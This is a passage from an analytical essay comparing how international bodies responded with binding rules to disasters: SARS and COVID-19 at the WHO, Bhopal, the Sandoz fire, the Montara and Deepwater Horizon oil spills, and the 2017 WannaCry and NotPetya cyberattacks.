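The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency, after hearing from the affected government and a committee of experts. The Director-General can then make non-binding recommendations to all countries, for example on travel. Governments also accepted a duty to build, within five years, their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. The Regulations contain no penalty for breaking these rules, and in 2005 members set up no permanent committee to check compliance.

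### Whether SARS created the rules or hurried them

The 1995 request already pointed towards the most important change, extending the Regulations beyond the three listed diseases, so SARS gave members a reason to finish the revision rather than the idea for it. They had gone eight years without adopting a revision, then adopted one two years after the resolution of May 2003.

The outbreak probably influenced the content of the new Regulations as well. Phelan and Gostin write that SARS exposed "marked inadequacies" in the old Regulations, and the new duties on rapid reporting and verification address the delays of early 2003. Some of these duties might have been included without the outbreak, but governments had less reason to weaken them after seeing a disease that the old Regulations did not list spread by air.

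Between 1995 and 2003 the WHO had the mandate, the staff, a request from its members and an opt-out procedure, but these were not enough to produce new rules, just as the IMO's were not enough to produce rules on ferry doors before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. Once SARS made the revision urgent, members did not need to found an organization or argue about which one should act. This fits the weak form of the claim, although there is no similar modern outbreak without a WHO to compare it with.

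### COVID-19 and the amended Regulations

The 2005 Regulations were in force when COVID-19 appeared in China in late 2019. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. Countries have since reported about seven million deaths. Critics argued that many governments had not complied with the Regulations. The rules also focused mainly on detecting and containing disease, with little on how poorer countries would obtain vaccines.

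In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments. At first, members could agree only on a faster timetable for future changes. In May 2022 they cut the wait between the official notice of an amendment and its entry into force from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting it from 18 months to 10. The old timetable still applied to this change, so it did not take effect until 31 May 2024.

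By then governments had submitted more than 300 proposals for the main revision. Phelan and Gostin write that the talks nearly collapsed. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its annual session, and did so by consensus, according to a European Union decision. The Director-General sent the official notice on 19 September 2024, and the amendments entered into force exactly a year later.

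The amendments to the International Health Regulations contain much less than governments had proposed. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and that requires a rapid international response. Each government must name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The WHO must help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and other products during an emergency.

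Members compromised on the costlier and more intrusive proposals. Developing countries asked for a new fund and got a mechanism to coordinate existing funding. The United States and the EU wanted closer checks on compliance, but the new committee of governments can only advise and assist. Governments' financial duties depend on their own laws and "available resources". As with nuclear safety, states accepted duties to report and coordinate more readily than duties that could be expensive.

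### Who opted out

Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments. Eleven did: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had earlier rejected the faster timetable, so the old two-year wait still applied to them. The amendments took effect on schedule for about 180 of the 196 states then party to the Regulations.

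Seven of the eleven governments did not oppose the content of the amendments but rejected them because their constitutions required parliament or another domestic body to approve new obligations first, and there was not enough time. Germany said it greatly regretted having to reject the text and would withdraw the rejection once its legislation was complete. Other governments, including those of France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for up to another year to change their laws. The British government finished its review within the ten months and accepted all the amendments, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament.

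These rejections show a limit of opt-out amendment. A government that needs parliamentary approval can't safely stay silent, so it has to reject the text and reconsider it later. Members shortened the deadline in 2022, which brought the main amendments into force a year sooner but probably also caused some of the rejections.

The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected on political grounds, chiefly that the rules interfered with national sovereignty. According to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), the US government formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, three and a half years after it had proposed changing the Regulations. A new administration had taken office in between.

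### The Pandemic Agreement

The second route began in March 2021, when political leaders from every region called for a binding treaty on pandemics. The *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026) by the Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response to COVID-19, says the leaders wanted the treaty to rest on solidarity, fairness and transparency. Negotiators hoped to finish by the May 2024 Assembly but could not, and members gave them another year.

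On 19 May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. WHO describes it as the world's first pandemic agreement and as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. It needs 60 ratifications, and governments cannot sign or ratify it until they have agreed on an annex.

#### The missing annex

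The annex concerns pathogen access and benefit-sharing. When a dangerous new virus appears, scientists and manufacturers need samples and the virus's genetic sequence to develop tests, vaccines and treatments. The country where the outbreak starts may be able to supply the samples and sequence within days. Many developing countries fear that they will hand over this material and then wait months for vaccines made with it, while richer countries buy the first doses.

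The Pandemic Agreement is meant to link the sharing of pathogen samples and data to the sharing of vaccines, treatments and tests. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of the relevant products available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify which pathogens the system covers, who holds the samples and data, and what manufacturers must sign and when.

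When members adopted the Agreement, they set up a working group to draft the annex. The group had held its second meeting by September 2025 (WHO (2025)). It was supposed to present a text to the Assembly in May 2026 but had not finished. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all members supported more time. The new deadline is the Assembly of May 2027, although a special session before then is possible (WHO (2026)).

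One dispute is over who controls pathogen samples and data. African governments have proposed what they call a federated model, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. To gain access, a manufacturer would have to accept that country's or region's terms for using the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The African group argues that access and benefits must be on an equal footing, since otherwise countries would have to share pathogens while companies shared vaccines only when it suited them.

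One objection to strict conditions is that manufacturers may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere, for example from a laboratory in another country that sequenced the same virus from an infected traveller. Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having prompt, lawful and traceable access to it. It also argued that countries will share more quickly if they can see what they receive in return. This is plausible, but it depends on manufacturers joining the system, and some may stay out and use whatever data they can find if the terms are too demanding.

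In September 2026 negotiators were also still discussing more basic questions, including how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", what role laboratories and sequence databases should have, and to whom an advisory group should report. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the delegations the group spoke to saw views converging, and that a few thought there was no reason to rush, given what was at stake.

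The talks seem to have gone better in November. After the working group met for two weeks, its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members reaffirmed their May 2027 goal for the annex. If they meet it, governments will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after the pandemic began.

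The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) cites 2024 and 2025 as grounds for optimism, because members negotiated until the last hour in both years and agreed each time. But they could agree in 2025 partly because they had postponed the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), which they cannot postpone again.

States can usually ratify a framework convention before they negotiate its later protocols, but here they made the annex a condition of signature. This protects developing countries from accepting duties before they know what they will get in return. However, a dispute over one part of the Agreement also delays all the rest, including parts no longer in dispute.

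General political support has not been enough to finish the annex. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against, according to The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026). The declaration called on negotiators to finish the annex, but it is soft law, so governments could vote for it without deciding who would get which vaccines.

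### The US withdrawal

The WHO Constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when Congress approved US membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the United States paid what it owed for the current financial year. President Donald Trump used this right in January 2025. *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that the WHO received the formal letter within days. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

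Leaving the WHO and rejecting the amendments were separate legal steps. States outside the WHO can be parties to the Regulations, as the Holy See is, and Phelan and Gostin distinguish membership from being a party. Withdrawal alone would therefore not clearly have freed the United States from the Regulations. The 2024 amendments do not bind it because it rejected them, as South Centre (2025), a policy organization of developing countries, also notes.

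The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and other governments also reduced their contributions. According to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. It had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and has since lost 2,371, about a quarter, through redundancies and voluntary departures.

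China has only partly filled the funding gap left by the US withdrawal from the WHO. It now pays the largest membership fee, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised another $500 million over five years, but Newtalk reports that 17 months later there was no record of any specific payment.

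The withdrawal did not stop the WHO from making rules. Members adopted the Pandemic Agreement four months after the US notice, without US negotiators, and the amended Regulations took effect four months after that. The working group on the annex held formal meetings in July, September and November 2026 despite the cuts. An organization can evidently keep its procedures running for some time after its richest member leaves.

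The parties to the nuclear safety convention chose differently in 2015 and gave up a binding amendment that would have achieved little without the United States and other big operators. A duty to report outbreaks is useful even if one large country refuses it, because the next outbreak may start in a country that has accepted it. Vaccine sharing is closer to the nuclear case because many important manufacturers are American, and the Agreement cannot oblige a government outside it to make them share their products. Individual companies could still sign contracts with the WHO.

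COVID-19 contributed to the US withdrawal. The Trump administration accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic, and Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said it had ignored an early warning from Taiwan. Whether or not the criticism is fair, a disaster can damage the organization that states would otherwise use to respond to it. The explanation under test mostly assumes that a standing organization survives the disaster intact.

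### The two routes compared

| Outbreak | Binding rule | Route | Months from outbreak to adoption | Months from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, March 2003 | 2005 Regulations | Opt-out | 26 | 25 |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | 2024 amendments to the Regulations | Opt-out | 51 | 16 |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Ratification | 62 | Not in force after 18 |

Unlike a shipwreck or an explosion, an outbreak has no exact date, so the start dates in the table are the days the WHO issued its global alert on SARS and described COVID-19 as a pandemic.

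Members adopted the 2024 amendments only 11 months before the Agreement, so the choice of route made a modest difference up to adoption and a larger one afterwards. The amendments were binding on most countries within 16 months of their adoption. By December 2026, more than 18 months after the Agreement was adopted, no government had been able to sign it. Article 20 gives members 18 months to act on a new agreement, and that period ended in November if it is counted from adoption.

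Procedure does not explain all of this difference, because the two texts also differed in content. Negotiators left the sharing of pathogens and vaccines out of the amendments and put it in the Agreement. Disagreement over how to share them has delayed the Agreement. Ratification has not started, so any delay it causes will add to the existing one.

COVID-19 also fits poorly with the weak form of the claim. It killed several thousand times as many people as SARS, yet WHO members took almost twice as long to adopt new rules. The WHO had a mandate, experts, an existing text and an opt-out procedure, but the process took 51 months, compared with 21 for the *Titanic* conference, which had no organization behind it. As after Fukushima, having the right organization in place did not lead to binding rules quickly.

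After COVID-19, two of the five conditions that Norman lists in The Option Space were clearly present: an established body and harm that crossed borders. But the main states' incentives differed. After SARS, almost every government gained from knowing sooner about outbreaks elsewhere. This time, the countries that wanted guaranteed vaccines and the countries that made them asked each other for different things, and some governments had come to distrust the WHO.

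Members might have avoided ratification by putting more of the Agreement into the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin argue that the 2024 amendments confirm a broad reading of Article 21, because they include provisions on equity, finance and medical products, which go well beyond quarantine. On that reading, the Assembly could use the opt-out route for more ambitious rules. But eleven governments rejected even the modest changes of 2024. A binding duty to share vaccines would probably have led more to opt out, and those with large manufacturers would have had the strongest reason.

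## Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon: disasters outside any agency's mandate

Unlike shipping, nuclear power, aviation and health, chemical plants and offshore oil wells had no global agency when their disasters occurred. States took more than eight years after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 to adopt a global treaty on major chemical accidents. They have never adopted a global treaty on liability for oil spills from offshore wells, despite two large blowouts in 2009 and 2010. Both outcomes fit the claim, but they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear, because existing organizations worked in related fields and could have done more if their members had wanted it.

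### Bhopal and the first new rules

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The death toll is still disputed. The first official count was about 2,300, while some campaigners put the total, including later deaths, above 20,000. Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy among world’s major industrial accidents in a century* reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, has cited an Indian government estimate of 15,000 deaths over the years. The leak affected more than 600,000 people.

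The first new laws were national. In 1985 India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims in court, and in 1986 it passed a general law on environmental protection. The United States passed a law in 1986 requiring companies to tell local officials and residents about the hazardous chemicals they hold.

The European Community acted sooner than any global body. Its members had adopted a directive on major chemical accidents in 1982, after a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A directive is a binding law that each member state must carry out through its own legislation. In March 1987, 28 months after Bhopal, the members amended the directive to cover more plants. The Bhopal leak had harmed nobody in Europe, but the Community already had a directive to amend and the power to bind its members.

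The OECD followed in July 1988 with a binding decision that requires neighbouring member governments to exchange information about plants where an accident could cause damage across their border. India belonged to neither organization, so these rules did not apply there.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had members from every region, but it chose a voluntary approach. *Commemorating 25 Years of Awareness and Preparedness for Emergencies at Local Level* (Schulberg 2012) describes how UNEP began work on local preparedness in 1986, after Bhopal and several other industrial accidents, and published a handbook in 1988. The resulting programme, APELL, takes a community through ten steps, from identifying local hazards to testing a joint emergency plan. Company managers, officials, emergency services and residents meet in a coordinating group. Anyone can start the process, with or without UNEP's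 help. By 2012 at least 80 communities in more than 30 countries had used it, a small number for a worldwide industry. India had the first national centre, but no government has a duty to take part.

UNEP could have organized treaty talks. In March 1985, less than four months after Bhopal, states adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which they had negotiated under UNEP. They adopted another UNEP treaty, on trade in hazardous waste, in 1989. But no group of governments wanted to use UNEP for a treaty on chemical plants.

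UNEP was much weaker in emergencies. Goldstein's *Proposal for Institutionalization of Emergency Response to Global Environmental Disasters* (1992) describes a UNEP centre for urgent environmental assistance that was due to open that year for an 18-month trial. Young volunteers would staff it and compile lists of experts and equipment. Goldstein wanted a permanent body with trained personnel, transport and its own funding.

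### The ILO's convention on major accidents

Bhopal is an imperfect example of a missing organization, mainly because of the ILO, which was founded in 1919 and had made rules on dangerous substances at work from its first year. Its annual conference, in which employers and trade unions vote alongside governments, can adopt conventions that bind the members that ratify them.

ILO officials visited India after the disaster and suggested a control system like the Seveso directive, according to Down To Earth's *ILO readies convention on safety standards for industry*. In November 1989 the ILO's Governing Body decided to prepare a code of practice. ILO (1991) records that 21 experts met in October 1990 to draft it, seven each from governments, employers and workers. The code was soft law, but on 22 June 1993, eight and a half years after Bhopal, the ILO's conference adopted a binding text, Convention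 174.

ILO's *Convention (No. 174) concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents* (1993) applies to plants that hold more than a threshold quantity of a hazardous substance. Its main duties are:

- Employers must identify such plants, notify the authorities, assess the risks and write a safety report.
- Governments must inspect the plants, make sure that emergency plans exist for the surrounding area and have a policy for separating plants from housing.
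- Workers may interrupt an activity if their training and experience give them good reason to fear an imminent major accident.
- If an accident could affect another country, the government must provide that country with safety information and a prompt warning.
- A government that bans a substance, technology or process as a possible cause of major accidents must tell countries that import it about the ban and the reasons.

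The last duty's ban on harmful secrecy would not have helped Bhopal, because the United States had not prohibited methyl isocyanate, which Union Carbide also produced in West Virginia. The convention leaves the threshold quantities to national law, so each government has considerable control over how many of its plants the rules cover. Governments with serious practical difficulties may also phase in the measures under a fixed timetable.

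Despite this flexibility, few governments have ratified it. Two ratifications, by Sweden and Armenia, were enough to bring it into force on 3 January 1997. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, lists 19 parties as of June 2026, about a tenth of the ILO's membership. China, Germany, Japan and the United States are not among them. India ratified in June 2008, more than 23 years after the leak. Down To Earth had reported before the 1993 conference that 52 governments, including India's, favoured a binding convention. Many of them evidently supported adopting one but were not ready to join it.

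The ILO had staff, a treaty procedure and a mandate over safety at work. That mandate did not fit Bhopal perfectly, since most of the victims lived near the plant and did not work there. But this did not stop its members from writing a convention in 1993 that also protects the public and the environment, and they could have started that work earlier.

A comparison with nuclear power also weakens the case that a specialized agency would have produced a treaty much sooner. Convention 174 was adopted 103 months after Bhopal, and its closest nuclear equivalent, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 98 months after Chernobyl. In both cases, most of that time passed before formal drafting began. Only the treaties on notification and assistance followed Chernobyl much faster.

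The IAEA may have made more difference after states adopted the nuclear convention. That convention has far more parties than Convention 174, including the countries with the most reactors. Even this comparison is uncertain, because far fewer countries have nuclear reactors than have chemical plants, and nuclear regulators already knew one another well.

The ILO's conventions are also hard to keep up to date. Graczyk (2026), in *Chemicals and the World of Work*, notes that the Benzene Convention of 1971 still sets a ceiling of 25 parts per million in workplace air. The European Union has decided to cut its own binding limit from 0.5 to 0.2 parts per million. The EU limit is an average over an eight-hour shift rather than a ceiling, but the gap is still large. ILO members have no opt-out procedure for lowering the convention's limit. They plan to start negotiations in June 2027 on a replacement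 for this convention and four other early texts on single chemicals. The revision does not cover Convention 174.

### The Sandoz fire

On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a chemical warehouse belonging to the Swiss company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. Firefighting water washed toxic substances into the Rhine. Nobody died in the fire, but the runoff formed a red plume 70 kilometres long that flowed through France and Germany to the Netherlands and killed hundreds of thousands of fish, according to EECentre, a training site for environmental emergencies. The Rhine countries had an alarm system, but UN Today reports that nobody activated it until almost a day after the spill.

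Those countries also had a commission for protecting the river. In October 1987, eleven months after the fire, their ministers agreed through the commission on a clean-up programme that was not legally binding.

The binding response came from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members include the countries of Europe and North America. By its own account, UNECE had experience of writing environmental treaties, starting with a convention on air pollution in 1979. It also had a code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes that cross borders. In March 1992, negotiators adopted the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents. They mention the code in its preamble, reproduced by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental agreements. The convention requires governments to work with their neighbours on preventing accidents that could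 cause harm across a border, prepare emergency plans and warn one another quickly.

The convention took more than five years to adopt and another eight to enter into force, in April 2000. Some of the governments it was meant to protect joined even later. The Netherlands, at the downstream end of the spill, ratified in November 2006, twenty years after the fire, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Transboundary Effect of Industrial Accidents*. The United States and Canada signed in 1992 but have not ratified. The convention now has 43 parties, including the European Union. Slow ratification probably did less harm than it might seem, because EU members already had the Seveso directive and apply EU rules in their dealings with one another.

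States took over three years less to adopt a treaty after Sandoz than after Bhopal, although Sandoz killed no one and Bhopal killed thousands. It probably helped that a regional body could draft the treaty and that Sandoz caused damage in several countries, but the effects of the two causes can't be separated in this case. UNECE's convention would not have covered Bhopal even if India had been a party, because it applies only to accidents that could harm another country.

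Sandoz also shows that a treaty can be slow even when a drafting body exists and the harm crosses borders. The first treaties after Chernobyl, which also polluted several countries, took only five months, but their negotiators could build on the IAEA's recent guidelines. UNECE's negotiators had less to start from and also addressed prevention.

### Montara and Indonesia's proposal

On 21 August 2009 a well blew out at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea. The Australian subsidiary of a Thai company operated the platform, which stood in Australia's exclusive economic zone, the waters where a coastal state controls resources such as oil. Indonesia's *Proposal to add a new work programme item to address liability* (2010) describes oil slicks that spread over 5,800 square miles and entered Indonesian waters. Indonesia found that fishermen's catches in Kupang had fallen sharply and nearby coastal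 communities were producing less seaweed.

Australia had promptly told Indonesia about the blowout under a 1996 agreement. But the victims could not claim compensation under the Civil Liability Convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* spill, because it covers oil from tankers, not wells. Seaweed farmers had to sue the operator in an Australian court, and the operator agreed to pay 192.5 million Australian dollars only in November 2022, 13 years after the spill.

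The second blowout drew far more attention. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 crew members and releasing about 4 million barrels of oil. The association of maritime lawyers that had supplied a draft for the 1969 liability treaty later observed that the two blowouts highlighted the lack of any convention in force on liability for such spills (CMI 2018).

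In September 2010 Indonesia asked the IMO's Legal Committee to write a treaty on liability for damage from offshore wells. The operator of a well would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance, and victims could claim directly from the insurer. Governments might also create a fund to pay claims beyond the insured amount. Most of this came from the IMO's treaties on tanker spills. Indonesia pointed out that BP, the company behind the Deepwater Horizon well, might be able to pay for all the damage but that a smaller company might not. It wanted the committee to finish in 2013 and the treaty to enter into force in 2015.

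### What the Legal Committee decided

IMO's *Legal Committee (LEG)* (2010) reports that the committee supported the proposal in principle in November 2010. Some delegations argued that no other international forum had a better mandate and that the IMO had already adopted protocols on attacks against fixed platforms. The committee recommended changing the organization's strategic plan to allow for the work, but the IMO's Council sent the recommendation back for the committee to reconsider.

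Members of IMO's Legal Committee disagreed on two questions at their April 2012 session, and the *Report of the Legal Committee on the Work of Its Ninety-Ninth Session* (2012) sets out both in detail.

The first was whether the IMO could act at all. Brazil argued that the organization's founding treaty limited its pollution work to ships, and that under the law of the sea it could deal with platforms only where they affected navigation. Cyprus and others replied that the IMO had taken on piracy and maritime security although the treaty did not mention them. Two IMO pollution treaties already applied to platforms. One limits the oil content of their routine discharges to 15 parts per million, and the other requires operators to have emergency plans and report spills.

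The second question was whether the world needed a treaty. Supporters said that oil did the same damage whether it came from a ship or a rig, and that drilling licences did not settle who would pay for damage in neighbouring countries. Opponents feared that a treaty would interfere with coastal states' right to regulate their own oil industries. Brazil argued that a drilling accident rarely affects other countries, while shipping can pollute any coast. Some delegations saw no compelling need for a liability treaty while no international rules governed drilling safety. This argument is weak, since victims need compensation most when safety rules are poor.

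A suggestion to ask the UN's law-of-the-sea office about the IMO's mandate was not pursued. The IMO's head of legal affairs replied that the member states themselves had to decide what the organization's founding treaty allowed.

The committee concluded that there was "no compelling need to develop an international convention" and that bilateral and regional agreements were the best way to deal with the problem. It chose to prepare guidance for governments that wanted such agreements. Östman (2012), writing for the environmental group Bellona, names Britain, Norway, the United States and Canada among the states that blocked Indonesia's proposal. Indonesia produces oil offshore, as do those four states and Brazil, so having an offshore industry did not by itself determine a government's position.

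Denmark and Indonesia continued to lead the work, chairing a meeting of 33 countries on the draft guidance in April 2015, according to Maritime Professional's *Transboundary Oil Pollution Debated in IMO* (2015). The draft covered model bilateral or regional agreements on liability and compensation (CMI 2015). The Legal Committee later adopted a guidance document and agreed that no further work was needed.

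The maritime lawyers have since tried to write a convention themselves. CMI's *Brief Comment on the Background and Current Status of the Draft Convention* describes a draft that CMI first circulated to its working group in October 2021. It would require operators to contribute to a compensation fund. Most of the group want it to cover restoring the environment as well as economic losses, but a minority disagree. Even the definition of "craft" was still in dispute in the version in CMI (2023).

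The *Torrey Canyon* spill led to a liability treaty within 32 months, although the IMO had no legal committee when the ship ran aground. By the time of the Montara spill, the committee had four decades of experience and several treaties to copy.

### What governments did instead

Governments made several other rules after Deepwater Horizon, but none was a substitute for a global liability treaty. In June 2010 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on the need to share good practice in preventing offshore accidents. In September the commission that protects the North-East Atlantic recommended that its members review their drilling rules. Both texts appeared within five months of the explosion, and neither was legally binding.

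The European Union adopted a binding directive on offshore safety in June 2013, 38 months after the explosion. Companies must assess the risk of major accidents before they drill, and licence holders must pay to prevent and repair environmental damage. The directive bound Britain, then an EU member, even though Britain had opposed global rules at the IMO.

Mediterranean states had already adopted a protocol on offshore drilling in 1994, and it entered into force in March 2011. Some of them have still not joined. The *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the OFOG Group Sub-Group* (2025), from REMPEC, the region's marine pollution centre, shows officials reviewing progress on ratification and a new action plan for 2026 to 2035.

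In May 2013 the eight Arctic states signed a binding agreement to prepare for oil spills, warn one another and help with the response. They had negotiated it through the Arctic Council, a regional forum. Canada, Norway and the United States were among the governments that had resisted a liability treaty at the IMO, but they accepted binding duties on the same kind of accident so long as those duties did not settle how much an operator must pay foreign victims. States had made a similar choice after Chernobyl, when they left compensation for later.

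### No organization, a disputed mandate or unwilling members

A missing organization, an inadequate mandate and a lack of political will can look the same from outside, since each may result in no treaty, but they call for different remedies. States can found an organization or extend an existing one's mandate, but neither step helps much if the members do not want a rule.

Offshore drilling comes closest to having no international organization responsible for its safety, since no global body sets standards for well design as the IMO does for ships. The ILO could act on the safety of chemical plants, but its members were slow to do so, and most have not ratified the resulting convention.

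Liability for offshore spills is the hardest to classify. The dispute over the IMO's mandate was real, but it does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Most delegations that spoke in 2010 supported taking up the subject, and in 2012 the committee agreed to write guidance on it, although a strict reading of the mandate would have ruled out guidance as well as a treaty. The members seem to have accepted that the IMO could discuss the subject but not that it should create new legal duties.

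The unclear mandate still helped the opponents by letting them argue about procedure and postpone the question of who should pay. The committee had given its support seven months after Deepwater Horizon, but the dispute over the strategic plan took the next 17 months. With a clear mandate, the committee could have started drafting in November 2010. The same governments might still have blocked the treaty later, but they would have had to oppose it on its merits. The delay is the best evidence in these cases that a prepared organization matters.

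Broader surveys of disaster law also suggest that binding rules tend to appear where a standing organization covers the subject. *Regulating disasters* (Aronsson-Storrier and da Costa, 2017) gives three treaties as examples of rules on man-made hazards, one each from the IAEA, the IMO and the ILO. Goldstein noted in 1992 that most treaties on international disasters dealt with oil spills, a subject on which the IMO had long been active. However, an organization may also exist because governments already cared about the subject, so the pattern does not show whether the organization or the concern came first.

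### Whether harm across borders explains the outcomes

| Disaster | Serious harm abroad | Binding rule | States covered | Months from disaster to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, December 1984 | None | Amended Seveso directive | European Community members | 28 |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | None | ILO Convention 174 | 19 parties | 103 |
| Sandoz, November 1986 | France, Germany, Netherlands | UNECE convention | 43 parties | 65 |
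| Montara, August 2009 | Indonesia | No global liability treaty | None | None |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | Little | EU offshore safety directive | EU members | 38 |

Cross-border harm explains the difference between Bhopal and Sandoz at least as well as the lack of a standing organization does. The Rhine carried the Sandoz chemicals from Switzerland into other countries, while foreign governments could treat Bhopal as an Indian tragedy.

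But Montara does not fit this explanation, because oil crossed a border and the affected country's government asked for a treaty but got only guidance. The two European directives do not fit it either. Bhopal did no damage in Europe and Deepwater Horizon did most of its damage in the United States, but European governments adopted binding rules after both. They had similar industries at home and belonged to an organization that could make law for them.

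Whether a disaster leads to binding rules may depend more on how many governments expect to be the next victim than on whether it crossed a border. Fallout from Chernobyl reached many countries, several of them rich and influential, and any tanker can foul almost any coast. The Montara spill harmed fishing and seaweed-farming communities in one country, Indonesia. Most other governments could regard it as a matter for Indonesia and Australia to settle, which is close to what the Legal Committee recommended.

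## Cyberattacks: WannaCry, NotPetya and rules made without an agency

In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks each did damage in many countries within days, so most governments had reason to fear being the next victim. No global agency was responsible for cybersecurity, and states adopted no new binding rule against attacking one another through computer networks. This fits both forms of the claim, but the lack of an agency was not the only obstacle. Western governments concluded that states had carried out both attacks, and the leading powers wanted to remain free to run their own cyber operations.

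### The two attacks

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking files on computers and demanding payment to release them. It affected 300,000 computers in 150 countries, including machines at 48 trusts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks*. Hospitals cancelled appointments and procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues put the cost to the NHS at £92 million and the worldwide loss at about $8 billion.

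The US government blamed North Korea seven months later, in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand supported the accusation.

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The British government judged that its main purpose was to disrupt Ukraine's banks, energy companies and public offices, although it looked like another attempt at extortion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. The program also spread to companies elsewhere, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* put the total damage at billions of dollars. On 15 February 2018, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to the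 Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

### What existed in 2017

The UN had discussed the security of computer networks since 1998. From 2004 it did most of this work through Groups of Governmental Experts, temporary bodies that studied the subject for a year or two and then dissolved. Each group could make recommendations only if every member agreed.

The group that reported in 2015 produced a set of voluntary norms. *Back to Square One?*, a paper from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes three of them. States should not target one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, should not interfere with the teams that respond to computer emergencies, and should help a victim state when it asks if the attack comes from their territory.

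A neighbouring field also had a standing organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with its own staff and binding regulations. But its members disagreed over whether its mandate should extend to the internet and its security, and in 2012 the United States and many European governments refused to sign its revised regulations. CCDCOE counts that dispute among the early signs of the UN experts' later trouble.

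The only widely accepted binding treaty was the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe adopted in November 2001 and which entered into force in July 2004. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and help one another investigate them. States outside Europe can join, and the convention had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia and North Korea are not among them. The convention is about catching criminals and does not regulate what governments do to each other.

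### The expert group fails between the attacks

A new expert group with members from 25 countries held its last session in New York from 19 to 23 June 2017. The session began five weeks after WannaCry and ended four days before NotPetya.

Much of the text was uncontroversial. The group's German chair, Karsten Geier, later described proposals for one state to officially notify another of a malicious incident, and for states to request and provide assistance. The two conventions that states adopted after Chernobyl cover the same subjects, but the experts were writing only voluntary guidance.

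The experts could not agree on how existing international law applies to cyberattacks. Michele Markoff, the US expert, wanted the report to confirm that three bodies of law apply: the right of self-defence, the laws of war, and the rules on countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's breach. In *Explanation of Position*, Markoff (2017) accused the governments that refused to confirm this of believing they could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

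Russia, China and Cuba opposed the text. Cuba argued that it would legitimize cyberwar. Andrei Krutskikh, the Russian envoy, said states should not be allowed to retaliate until they had reliable technical and legal means of identifying an attacker. His concern was reasonable, since the United States took seven months to name a culprit for WannaCry, but leaving the law unstated did not prevent mistaken retaliation either.

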